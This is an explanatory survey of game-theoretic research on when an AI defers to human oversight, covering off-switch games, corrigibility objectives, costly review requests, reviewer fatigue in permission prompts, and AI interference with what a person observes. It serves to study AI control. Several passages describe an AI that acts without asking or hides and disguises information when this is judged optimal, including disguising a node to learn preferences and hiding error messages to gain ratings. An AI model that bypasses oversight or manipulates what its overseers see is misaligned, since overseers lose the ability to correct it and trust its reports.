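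At x = 1, it makes no difference whether she draws a conclusion from the request, because she would approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0 either way. At x = 6, if she doesn't know the code type, she expects an average of −1 on version 1.0 and (5 − 6)/2 = −½ on version 2.0, so she refuses everything and the team gets at most 0. But if she knows that the AI drops legacy code and asks only about modern code, she can infer the code type from the request itself, without a written message from the AI. She then approves on version 2.0, and the team gets 5/4.

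The request is informative only because the AI doesn't always make it. If a designer required this AI to ask about every piece of code, the human would go back to refusing everything, and the payoff would fall from 5/4 to 0. Likewise, in Tong's oversight game, the AI's request reveals what it observed if it asks after only one of its two possible observations. If it asks after both, the human learns nothing from the request.

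### A better-informed human can get fewer requests

If the AI acts alone because the human lacks information, giving her more of it might seem certain to make the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues show that this is wrong, using a variant of the File Deletion Game. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the AI sees the code type, and running the code pays:

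| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, she approves. If it is a 1, the average payoff from running the code is (1 − 2)/2 = −½ for type A and (−5 + 3)/2 = −1 for type B, so she refuses either way. The AI does best to defer on both types, and the team's average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

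Now let her see the full version number. She can approve on version 1.1, where type B code earns 3, and still refuse on version 1.0, where it would lose 5. But if the AI keeps deferring on both types, she also approves type A code on version 1.1, which loses 2, and refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have earned 1. Under her new policy, type A code brings in −2 + 3 = 1 if the AI defers and 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 if it simply runs the code. So the AI runs type A code itself and defers only on type B:

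(1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 8/6 = 4/3

Now that the human knows more, the team earns more, even though the AI asks her in half of the cases instead of all of them. Half of the gain comes from her better information, which would raise the payoff from 1 to 7/6 even if the AI had to defer every time. Letting the AI run type A code adds the other 1/6.

Implicit communication does not cause the drop in deferring. The human in this example makes the same decisions whether or not she draws conclusions from the AI's requests, so Garber and colleagues get the same result for a human who decides as if the AI were not there.

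### Which states a team can reach

Garber and colleagues explain these results by the set of states in which the action goes ahead. Ideally, this set would contain every state with a positive payoff and no state with a negative one, but private observations limit which sets the team can achieve. New information makes new sets achievable. The optimal pair of policies produces the best achievable set, which may require the AI to defer more or less than before.

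Each column of the payoff tables stands for one thing the AI might observe. If the AI cannot send messages, it can allow the action in a whole column, block it in the whole column, or leave the decision to the human. The human cannot tell the deferred columns apart, so she has to approve the same rows in all of them.

In the three-version game, the best reachable set contains every state except the one with a payoff of −5. To reach it, the team must take the action in all of column A and in the lower two rows of column B. A human who sees only the first digit cannot approve 1.1 while refusing 1.0. She can if she sees both digits, but the two columns need different treatment, so the AI has to act in column A without deferring to her.

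The same reasoning explains why an AI that knows less may also defer less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a codebase, at some risk of introducing new ones. The programmer is a novice or an expert, which only she knows, and the AI sees how many bugs there are. The six states are equally likely, leaving the code alone pays 0, and a fix pays:

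| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can tell all three levels apart fixes the code without asking when there are many bugs and defers otherwise. When it defers, a novice approves the fix and an expert refuses it, so the fix goes ahead only where it helps, and the payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6. If the AI can only tell "few" from "more than a few", it has to treat the last two columns alike. Deferring on both gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7, while acting on both gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, so it acts. The payoff falls to 10/6, and the AI defers in a third of the cases instead of two thirds.

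### Too few messages

Messages loosen the restriction because the human can approve different rows after different messages. With one message for each column, she can treat every column separately, so an AI that can tell her everything it knows can always defer. With fewer messages, some columns have the same message, and she must approve the same rows for all of them.

Garber and colleagues show that adding a message can then make the AI defer less. In the following game, all twelve states are equally likely. The AI sees a colour and the human sees a number:

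| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Without messages, the AI defers on every colour and the human approves only on 4, so the payoff is 60/12 = 5. With two messages, the AI defers on red and green and tells her which it is. She approves red on 1 and 4 and green on 2 and 4, for a total of 30 on each colour. The AI acts on blue, which adds −2 − 2 + 3 + 20 = 19. The total is 79, so the payoff is 79/12, or about 6.6. If the AI always deferred, blue would have to share a message with red or green, and the total would fall to 78. With three messages, one for each colour, the AI can again defer every time, and the payoff is 83/12, or about 6.9.

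The table rescales the payoffs in Garber and colleagues' example and changes one of them, raising the payoff for blue and 3 from +2 to +3 on the new scale. With the original payoff and two messages, acting on blue ties with always deferring, at 78 each, so their example does not quite prove that the AI must defer less. The change breaks the tie, and their conclusion holds. They also point out that red and green can be made rarer and their payoffs proportionally larger, so that with two messages the AI almost never defers.

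Preventing the human from sending messages can have the same effect. In a larger example with twenty equally likely states, the human can send the AI one of two messages before it acts. The team gets every positive payoff and no negative one, for an average payoff of 1.3, and the AI defers in 40 per cent of cases. If she can't send a message, the average payoff falls to 1 and the AI defers in 20 per cent of cases. Without her message, the AI can't tell when it is worth asking her about certain observations, so it has to drop them.

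More messages never lower the best payoff, but like better information they can move the amount of deferring in either direction.

### Payoff and deferring are different aims

Hiding the second digit of the version number from the human makes the AI ask her every time instead of bypassing its off switch in half of all tasks, but it lowers the team's payoff from 4/3 to 1. A developer who judged designs by how often the AI defers would therefore hide the digit, while one who looked only at the payoff would show her the full number.

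By definition, the second design gives the human the highest payoff, but the payoff table may leave out some of her preferences. Garber and colleagues add that understanding when an AI avoids shutdown is useful, whether or not shutdown would be good. They ask designers to weigh payoff against deference for each use of the AI.

Always deferring lowers the payoff by 1/6 in the three-version game with the better-informed human, and by 3/4 in the original File Deletion Game. This loss disappears once the AI can tell the human everything it has seen. If the AI can easily give complete reports, there is little reason to let it act alone in games like these. Partial reporting is less reassuring, because it raises the payoff without necessarily restoring the AI's reason to defer.

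*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead changes what the AI maximises. The AI has five objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and earning the task payoff. They are weighted so that a gain in task payoff can never make up for a failure to defer. In the one-round game, this AI always defers, whatever it or the human has observed.

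Without messages, such an AI gets only the payoff of always deferring. But Nayebi's version of the game lets the AI send messages, and because the AI still gives the task payoff some weight, it has a reason to tell the human the code type. In the File Deletion Game, this raises the payoff back to 2. The truthfulness objective alone would not achieve this, because an AI could satisfy it by staying silent.

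Nayebi also proves that corrigibility, meaning roughly that an AI accepts correction and shutdown, is logically independent of whether the AI benefits the human. For example, if x is 6 in the File Deletion Game, a team with an AI that always defers and a human who approves everything gets (3 − 5 − 6 + 5)/4 = −¾. Nayebi guarantees an expected task payoff of at least zero if the human stops every action she expects to be worse than stopping and stopping does no harm on average. This guarantee is modest, since the human who refuses everything when x is 6 satisfies it with a payoff of exactly 0, while selective deferring would have earned 5/4.

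### What the model leaves out

The examples prove that more information or more messages can make an AI defer less, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in the real world. Their results also describe optimal play, so an AI whose training did not find the optimal policy might behave differently.

They name four further assumptions that future work could relax. One is that the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. They also assume that both sides start from the same probabilities, which they consider unlikely in real applications. A third assumption is that both sides have exactly the same payoffs, which would not hold for a coding agent that gets credit for every merged change.

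The third assumption is that the game lasts one round. Over many rounds, an AI may have new reasons to avoid shutdown, because staying on lets it affect later payoffs. Nayebi offers a theorem for repeated play, but its conditions are very restrictive. One is that a safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the four largest weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is at most the fourth-largest weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, or γ is below 1/9. The AI would then value a payoff in the next round at less than a ninth of the same payoff now, so the theorem does not cover an agent that plans far ahead.

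Finally, the human's feedback carries no penalty. In the File Deletion Game, the AI gains 5/2 on average by deferring on modern code instead of running or dropping it, so it should stop asking if the penalty for each request is greater than that. Tong includes separate penalties for the AI's request and the human's review, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it.

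## Asking for human review when requests cost time and may be ignored

In Tong's oversight game, every request for review lowers the team's payoff, and the human may wave the proposal through anyway. The AI has a proposal ready and knows whether it is harmful. The human doesn't, but she alone knows how much she values each possible outcome. The AI either proceeds or asks, and at the same moment the human decides whether to trust or to oversee:

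- If the AI proceeds, the proposal goes ahead and the human cannot stop it.
- If the AI asks and the human trusts, the proposal goes ahead and the team loses the cost of the request.
- If the AI asks and the human oversees, she approves the proposal or stops it, and the team loses the cost of the request and of her review.

Stopping pays 0 before these costs, and the payoff is common to both.

### The warehouse example

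A wheeled robot arm picks items from warehouse shelves. It proposes a fast, long-reach grab at an item on the top shelf, and its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound or broken. The operator has no background in robotics and sees only what happens afterwards:

| Outcome | Probability if sound | Probability if broken | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 0 | 0.70 | −1000 |
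| Item drops, minor spill | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and the operator knows the values. The expected payoff needs both:

Sound bracket: 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430

Broken bracket: 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840

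Both members put the prior probability of a broken bracket at 0.30. Without further information, the operator values the grab at 0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49, so she would let it go ahead.

Now suppose the bracket is broken. A request subtracts 100 from the payoff and a review subtracts nothing. The robot doesn't know which of two operators it is working for, and gives equal odds to the one described here and to one for whom the grab is worth at least 0 even with a broken bracket. But if the operator judges by her +49, she will trust the robot even if it asks for a review. A request would lose 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. The expected payoff is −840, even though the robot and the operator want the same thing and the robot knows the bracket is broken.

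### When asking pays

The result changes if both know that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. A request is then credible, in Tong's term, because it proves there is a hazard. The concerned operator stops the grab, and the team gets 0 instead of −840 before costs.

Let p be the probability that the human would want to stop a harmful proposal. When the bracket is broken, asking gains

p × 840 − 100

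This is positive if p is greater than 100/840, or about 0.12. The threshold doesn't depend on the prior probability of a broken bracket, because the robot already knows about the bracket when it decides whether to ask, and the operator finds out from the request. The prior only determines how often the gain arises. With p at 0.5, the average gain over never asking is 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96. This is the average of the 0.30 × 740 = 222 that a concerned operator gains and the 0.30 × 100 = 30 that the other kind loses to pointless requests.

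If the robot asked about sound brackets as well, its requests would carry no information, and the team would lose 100 each time.

An operator who ignores what the request implies decides on the prior alone. With q as the prior probability of harm, she stops the grab only if

(1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 < 0

which means that q must be greater than 430/1270, or about 0.34. Below that level the robot has no reason to ask. Above it, asking pays under the same condition as before, p greater than 0.12.

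In general, let H be the harm from a bad proposal, B the benefit from a good one, a the cost of a request and r the cost of a review. The two thresholds are

p* = a / (H − r)

q* = (B + r) / (B + H)

A review cost of 20 would raise them only slightly, to 0.122 and 0.354.

Harm is avoidable in the region between the two rules, where p is above p* but q is not above q*. In this region, the AI knows that its proposal is harmful, and stopping it would be worth the time a request takes, but the AI stays silent because the human would not act on a request. The warehouse is just inside this region, with q at 0.30 and the threshold at 0.34.

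It follows from Tong's numbers that a safer robot can produce worse results when a concerned operator ignores what its requests imply. If 35 per cent of brackets are broken, she is suspicious enough to stop the grab when asked, so the robot asks, and her expected payoff is 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5. If only 30 per cent are broken, she trusts the robot, it stops asking, and her payoff drops to 49. With credible requests, it would have risen to 271.

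### Why a person might ignore a request

Tong suggests that the human may not know when the AI asks, or that the interface may not present a request as a warning. But people also fail to treat requests as warnings when nobody has hidden the rules from them. Economists call players "cursed" if they neglect the link between what others know and what others do. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that a fully cursed player reasons correctly, but about a different game, in which each action's payoff is already averaged over everything she doesn't know. In the warehouse operator's version, the grab is worth +49 whether or not the robot asks.

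Timing may matter here. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, propose that people overlook what a hypothetical event would imply, but draw the right conclusion once they see it happen. In one example, a player knows that a trade is equally likely to lose her 1 or gain her 3. Her partner knows which, and wants to trade only if she would lose. If both decide at the same time, a player who makes this mistake expects an average gain of 1 and accepts, so the trade happens exactly when she would lose. If she first sees her partner accept, she works out why and declines. Cohen and Li cite laboratory experiments that find high rates of trade in similar simultaneous games, and others in which people reason better after seeing an event than when they have to imagine it.

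In Tong's setup, the human has to choose between trusting and overseeing the AI before she sees whether it has asked for review. People do the same when they tell a coding agent at the start of a session not to ask again. According to Cohen and Li, an operator who decides after the request arrives is more likely to wonder why the AI made it.

Explaining the AI's rule to her may not be enough, though. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computer players that copied the bidders' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against the idea that cursed players simply hold false beliefs about how others act. If people can know the rule and still fail to apply it, a request should state the conclusion outright, for example "the bracket is broken".

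### Two ways out over repeated rounds

So far the operator's prior has stayed at 0.30. Tong also studies repeated rounds in which the AI's private knowledge is about a lasting fact. In our example, the bracket stays broken and the robot keeps proposing the same grab. The operator can then learn about the hazard from outcomes or from requests.

In the warehouse, she learns quickly from outcomes. The stack never topples and items never drop when the bracket is sound, so either event proves that it is broken. Even a normal pick followed by instability is twice as likely with a broken bracket, so seeing one raises her probability that the bracket is broken from 0.30 to 0.46. Whatever happens in the first round, her probability ends up above 0.34, and she will stop the next grab if the robot asks. But the first grab, which gives her this information, has an average payoff of −840.

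Less telling outcomes take longer. Tong measures the operator's belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q). Each outcome adds the logarithm of a ratio, its probability if the proposal is harmful divided by its probability if it is not. Let L be the distance from the starting belief to the threshold, η the average step when the proposal really is harmful, and M the largest possible upward step. The expected number of rounds until she crosses the threshold is then

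at least L/η and at most (L + M)/η

The upper bound includes M because the last step can overshoot. The result requires that harmful and sound proposals have the same possible outcomes, and that η be positive, which means outcomes carry some information. The warehouse table fails the first condition, so it needed separate treatment.

Suppose that accidents follow one grab in five when the bracket is broken and one in ten when it is sound, and that the values keep the expected payoffs at −840 and +430. Then L is about 0.178, η about 0.044 and M about 0.693, so the bounds imply that she needs between 4 and 20 rounds on average before she is willing to step in. At 840 a round, the team loses between about 3,400 and 16,500 in that time.

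The other solution is for the robot to start asking even though its first request has no immediate effect. Tong assumes the operator responds one round late. She has already decided to trust the robot when the first request arrives, so the grab goes ahead and the team loses another 100. Afterwards she realizes that this robot asks only about broken brackets, and from the next round on she is ready to stop it.

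Tong compares a robot that asks in every round in which the bracket is broken with one that never asks. With a discount factor of γ, the requests cost 100/(1 − γ) in total. From the second round on, they save 840 per round if the operator is a concerned one, which is worth 840pγ/(1 − γ) on average. Asking is therefore better if

p > 100 / (840γ)

This is the one-round threshold divided by γ, because the savings start one round later. It can be met only if the request costs less than γ(H − r), which is 840γ here. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13, and if p is 0.5, making the early requests is worth 2,780 more than staying silent.

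The asking rule is deliberately crude, since the robot keeps asking an operator who doesn't mind the hazard. The operator knows about the bracket by the second round, so if she still lets the grab go ahead, the robot can tell that she doesn't mind. If it then stopped asking, the advantage over silence would rise to 3,185.

The harder problem is that the operator ignores a request when she makes her decision but treats it as proof one round later. Cohen and Li's theory makes this less strange than it looks, because she made her choice before she saw the request. But she can learn from the request in the next round only if she knows what makes the robot ask. Otherwise, only accidents can teach her. Both ways of learning also require the hazard to last. If every task brings a new shelf, she learns little about today's bracket from the one that broke yesterday.

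### What the paper leaves unsolved

Tong doesn't determine the best policy over many rounds, which might combine early requests with learning from outcomes. The paper also doesn't compare the two directly, since its benchmark for early requests is a robot that never asks. The simple thresholds assume two kinds of operator, two conditions of the proposal and no correlation between them. The two could plausibly be correlated, for example if the operators who handle fragile goods also work with the oldest shelves. The physical state doesn't carry over from round to round, so a toppled stack doesn't block the aisle for the next task. Tong names the version with a lasting physical state as the main open problem.

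The human in this game also cannot interrupt an AI that proceeds, though users of coding agents often can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often than other users did.

### The same moves without private information

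Tong took the four moves from *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati. In their game, both players see the whole state, including any danger, and each action affects what happens next. A request gives the human the chance to intervene but no new information.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to proceeding in some state because this raises its own payoff. The switch cannot harm the human if the game meets two conditions. First, the game must have a potential, which is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected payoff whenever that player alone changes policy. The human's payoff then equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's policy. Second, this remainder must not fall when the AI asks less. The AI's gain from switching raises the potential by the same amount, so the human's payoff cannot fall.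 The theorem is trivial when the human and the AI share a common payoff, since whatever the AI gains the human gains too.

They also prove that if any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, then one such pair has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost alone without giving up safety. But the players may not find it. In one of their tests, an AI crosses a grid with patches of lava. An unsafe step loses 50, and a request and a review cost 0.1 each. Leaving aside a small charge for every step, the immediate payoffs at the edge of the lava are:

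| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI proceeds | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to proceed and the human to trust it, because neither can prevent the accident alone. The warehouse failure can therefore still happen when both players have full information and a common payoff.

In the experiments, the players found the good equilibrium. On the grid, unsafe steps disappeared within 2,500 rounds of training. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models, one as the AI and one as the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On held-out tasks, the AI asked in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the model playing the human chose to oversee at similar rates. The two models learned from the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show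 that a person would adapt as well.

### Checking whether requests carry information

A designer can begin by counting false alarms. Applying Tong's payoffs to a robot that always asks about broken brackets and sometimes about sound ones gives a limit on how many a concerned operator will tolerate. Let F be the number of false alarms for each justified request. An operator who knows when the robot asks will stop the grab if the harm she prevents, 840, is more than the benefit she gives up, 430F, so F must be below 1.95.

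The team gains from asking only if F is lower still. With p at 0.5, each justified request gains 320 and each false alarm loses 0.5 × 430 + 100 = 315, so F must stay below about 1.02. If the operator can check the bracket herself without further loss, a false alarm loses only 100 and the limit rises to 3.2. These limits don't depend on how common hazards are, but the robot can make fewer requests when hazards are rarer. If one bracket in a hundred is broken and the operator cannot check, the robot may ask about only 1 per cent of the sound ones.

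Permission prompts in coding agents seem far outside such limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these prompts. If all their decisions were right, there would be 32 needless prompts for each useful one. Research on hospital software shows that a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Clinicians can override more than 90 per cent of medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and false alarms can turn overriding into a habit. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a sound response to a duplicate or unspecific alert.

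A better test is to plant a hazard and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code.

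Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how such fatigue affects safety. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews, then her reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20 per cent. If she is sent every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 per cent if she is sent only 64 per cent of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people.

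Rare requests can still fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested having users write rules in advance for what an agent could do, what it could not do and when it should ask. Users saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, but they approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133. This may be because the prompts came from the users' own rules. Such a rule triggers a prompt whenever the agent tries a certain type of action, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem, so the prompt contains none of the agent's private knowledge. A designer should therefore ask whether the same action would have triggered the same request if the AI had found no problem.

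The AI also has to apply a threshold that its users can rely on. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a rule much like Tong's, under which the AI should ask when its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. At the warehouse figures of 100 and 840, it should act alone only if it is at least 88 per cent sure. They tested eight language models, none of them among today's strongest, on decisions such as loan approvals. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its chance of being right was 53 per cent, while for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, that point was 91 per cent. A user who sees only the request therefore can't tell whether the model is in serious doubt or may well be right. When they trained one model to work through the costs explicitly, it followed the rule almost perfectly, as long as it received a reliable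 figure for its own accuracy.

Finally, the person reviewing a request has to be able to see what it is about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt had been uninformative. Prompts show commands instead of their effects, and approving a harmless-looking command to run a setup script can authorise anything the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information from outside it, such as earlier steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. In the warehouse, the robot could attach a photograph of the bracket to its request. The operator could then see the hazard for herself, without needing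 to know in what circumstances the robot asks.

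## Choosing what to show a person who cannot see everything

A robot that attaches a photograph of a broken bracket to its request is choosing what its operator sees. AI assistants often make such choices, for example when they search the web and return only a summary. In the games so far, the AI could act, ask or send a message, but it could not change what the human observed. Emmons and colleagues study games in which it can, and find that even an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants should sometimes block her view.

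### Interference is not the same as deception

An AI's action is observation-interfering if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but would have given the human a more informative observation, whatever the human does. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the second is a garbled version of the first and not the reverse. The definition requires equal effects because an AI sometimes has to choose between doing a job well and showing how it does it. For example, switching off a log is not interference in this sense if it makes a program run faster.

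The definition ignores what the human already knows, so hiding the operating system version from someone who saw it a minute ago can count as interference. Emmons and colleagues consider this a minor flaw because none of their examples depends on it.

They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy stays calibrated, even though interference can make her less certain. Suppose one test in five fails, and the AI shows every pass and hides every failure. A human who knows this rule correctly reads a blank screen as a failure. If the AI instead hides half of all results at random, a blank screen leaves her probability of failure at one in five, which is also correct. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes. She can start out unsure which policy the AI has, as long as the probabilities she gives the possible policies are calibrated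 too.

A human who mistakes the first AI for the second is worse off, because she still estimates the risk at one in five when the test has certainly failed.

### Hiding software versions that will not work

In Emmons and colleagues' main example, a user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She types a command that lists which of the ten versions are available. Only some of these are compatible with her other software. The AI knows which versions are compatible but cannot send her a message. It can only hide any of the versions from the list before she sees it. She then tries to install one version. The reward is 1 if that version is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

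If the AI hides nothing, the user has to guess. In the formal version of the example, all combinations of availability and compatibility in which at least one version works are equally likely, and there are 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527 of them. Whatever rule she uses to pick an available version, her choice works in (2¹⁰ − 1) × 2⁹ = 523,776 of these combinations, so her expected payoff is about 0.53. If the AI hides every incompatible version, everything left on the list works and the payoff is 1. The AI's private knowledge is therefore worth about 0.47.

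The AI has 1,024 possible actions here, and all of them except hiding nothing count as interference. Every optimal policy pair uses some that interfere. Whether removing entries from a list can inform the person who reads it depends on whether we judge one action or the whole policy.

Suppose the AI hides versions 3 and 7 and the user doesn't know why. She could have made the same list from the full one by crossing out those versions, so she has lost information and gained none. Now suppose she knows that the AI hides exactly the incompatible versions. She could not have made this list from the full one, because only the AI knows which versions to cross out. She now learns which of the available versions work, and she loses only the knowledge of whether an incompatible version was available, which never affects her payoff.

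Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects and immediate payoffs would give the human more informative observations, assuming she knows which policy the AI follows. By this standard, hiding the incompatible versions is not interference. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without policy-level interference.

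The proof extends the argument about adding noise behind Blackwell's ordering. It must also handle the possibility of infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last, so at each step it chooses, among the optimal policies, the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. No other policy with the same effects can then be more informative.

If we judge whole policies, an omission can also count as interference. Suppose the AI knows that a door is locked. It could try the handle in view of the human, which would change nothing except that she would learn the door is locked. If the AI doesn't try the handle, it withholds that information from her.

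In the CUDA example, the user doesn't need to know that the AI edits the list, because any version on it is a good choice. Emmons and colleagues say such a user observes naively, meaning she takes what she sees at face value. She gets the full payoff of 1, but the guarantee of calibrated beliefs doesn't apply to her, and she may wrongly conclude that the hidden versions are unavailable.

### When there is no need to hide anything

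If the AI has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine everything the AI sees, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. In another example, the AI tries to install CUDA on a remote machine, and the installation fails half the time. Logging is off, but the AI can turn it on first. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed.

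Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal AI switches logging on, which reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They cite work by Lang and colleagues in which an AI trained that way can have an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings.

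An AI that does have private information can also leave the human's observations alone if it can send her complete messages. In the CUDA example, it could show her the full list with a note naming the compatible versions, and the payoff would again be 1.

This second result assumes that messages take no effort to read and that the human understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt both assumptions, and expect interference to matter in practice even when the AI can send text. If reading the note loses the user 0.05, for instance, the note yields 0.95, which is far better than no help but worse than the filter. The difference grows with the amount the AI has read. Emmons and colleagues mention Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model that could take in roughly 100,000 lines of code at once, which is more than a supervisor can read to check one decision.

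### Changing the options to learn what the human wants

An AI may also interfere because it needs information from the human. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two nodes (machines in a computing cluster) for a job. A node is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether a node is GPU or CPU and a little about whether it is Intel or AMD, but the AI knows neither preference. Later, the AI must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

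The difficulty arises when both nodes on offer are CPU nodes. If the AI shows them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, and the AI doesn't learn whether she would prefer a GPU node. But it can make one of them look like a GPU node and see which one she picks.

Her first choice pays 1 if she gets the brand she likes, and the AI's later choice pays 10 if it matches the type she likes. Suppose that all her possible preferences are equally likely. The expected payoffs when both nodes are CPU nodes are then:

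- Honest display: she gets her brand, and the AI has to guess later, for 1 + 5 = 6.
- False display: she gets her brand half the time, and the AI later chooses correctly, for 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

Disguising a node gives up half a point now to gain five later. In general, disguising is worthwhile whenever the later choice matters more than the present one.

The team could also reach 10.5 with an honest display if she used her choice as a code, for example by choosing the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". The theorem for an AI without private information therefore still holds. But she would have to ignore the brands in front of her and agree on the code with the AI beforehand. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, so they assume that a human whose choice doesn't change the state of the world picks the option with the highest immediate payoff, which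 they call acting naively. In this game, every optimal policy pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an AI that interferes, and here the AI interferes by both definitions.

A code might be less far-fetched if the task repeats, since the methods in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* let the person and the AI learn what her actions should stand for. But both have to follow the learning method, and people who just want to run a job may not.

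If only the AI can send messages, it can still have a reason to interfere, because the human is the one who knows the missing fact. If both can send messages, no game requires interference, even if the human acts naively and assumes the AI is honest. In this example, she could pick her favourite brand and tell the AI that she prefers GPUs, for a payoff of 1 + 10 = 11. That is half a point more than interfering achieves, so asking is better unless the question takes up more than half a point's worth of her time. Emmons and colleagues accept that an AI with one decision to make should ask, but say they are concerned with AIs that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

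### Leaving out details to prevent mistakes

Some interference would be pointless if people always chose the best option. To model human error, Emmons and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

exp(β × expected payoff)

The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the human picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option. At a given β, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

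In their example, a user has to run a command with one of two flags (settings that change what the command does). Each flag is equally likely to be the right one. The wrong flag is worth 0 to her, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which reveals which flag is right and what it is worth, or a short summary, which reveals only which flag is right. Neither she nor the AI has private information.

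Take β = 1. With the manual, she faces a choice between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half:

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.497 + 0.366 ≈ 3.86

With the summary, the right flag is worth 4 on average, so she always chooses between 4 and 0:

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

With the manual, she picks the wrong flag 27 per cent of the time when the stakes are low and almost never when they are high. With the summary, she picks the wrong flag about 2 per cent of the time in both cases. She takes more care over the low-stakes decisions because she doesn't know the stakes are low.

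The effect in Emmons and colleagues' example comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. They introduce the example by pointing out that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation does not depend on the manual's length. The effect is small, at less than 2 per cent of the payoff, because the extra mistakes happen where they do least harm.

In this example, the least reliable people do better with the manual than with the summary. At β = 0.5, the manual yields about 3.71 and the summary 3.52. The two are equal at a β of about 0.77, and above that the summary is better. When β is close to zero, the expected payoff is roughly the average of the two options plus β times their variance. The variance averages 6.25 with the manual and is 4 with the summary. A user who chooses almost at random needs to see when the stakes are high, and the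 summary hides this.

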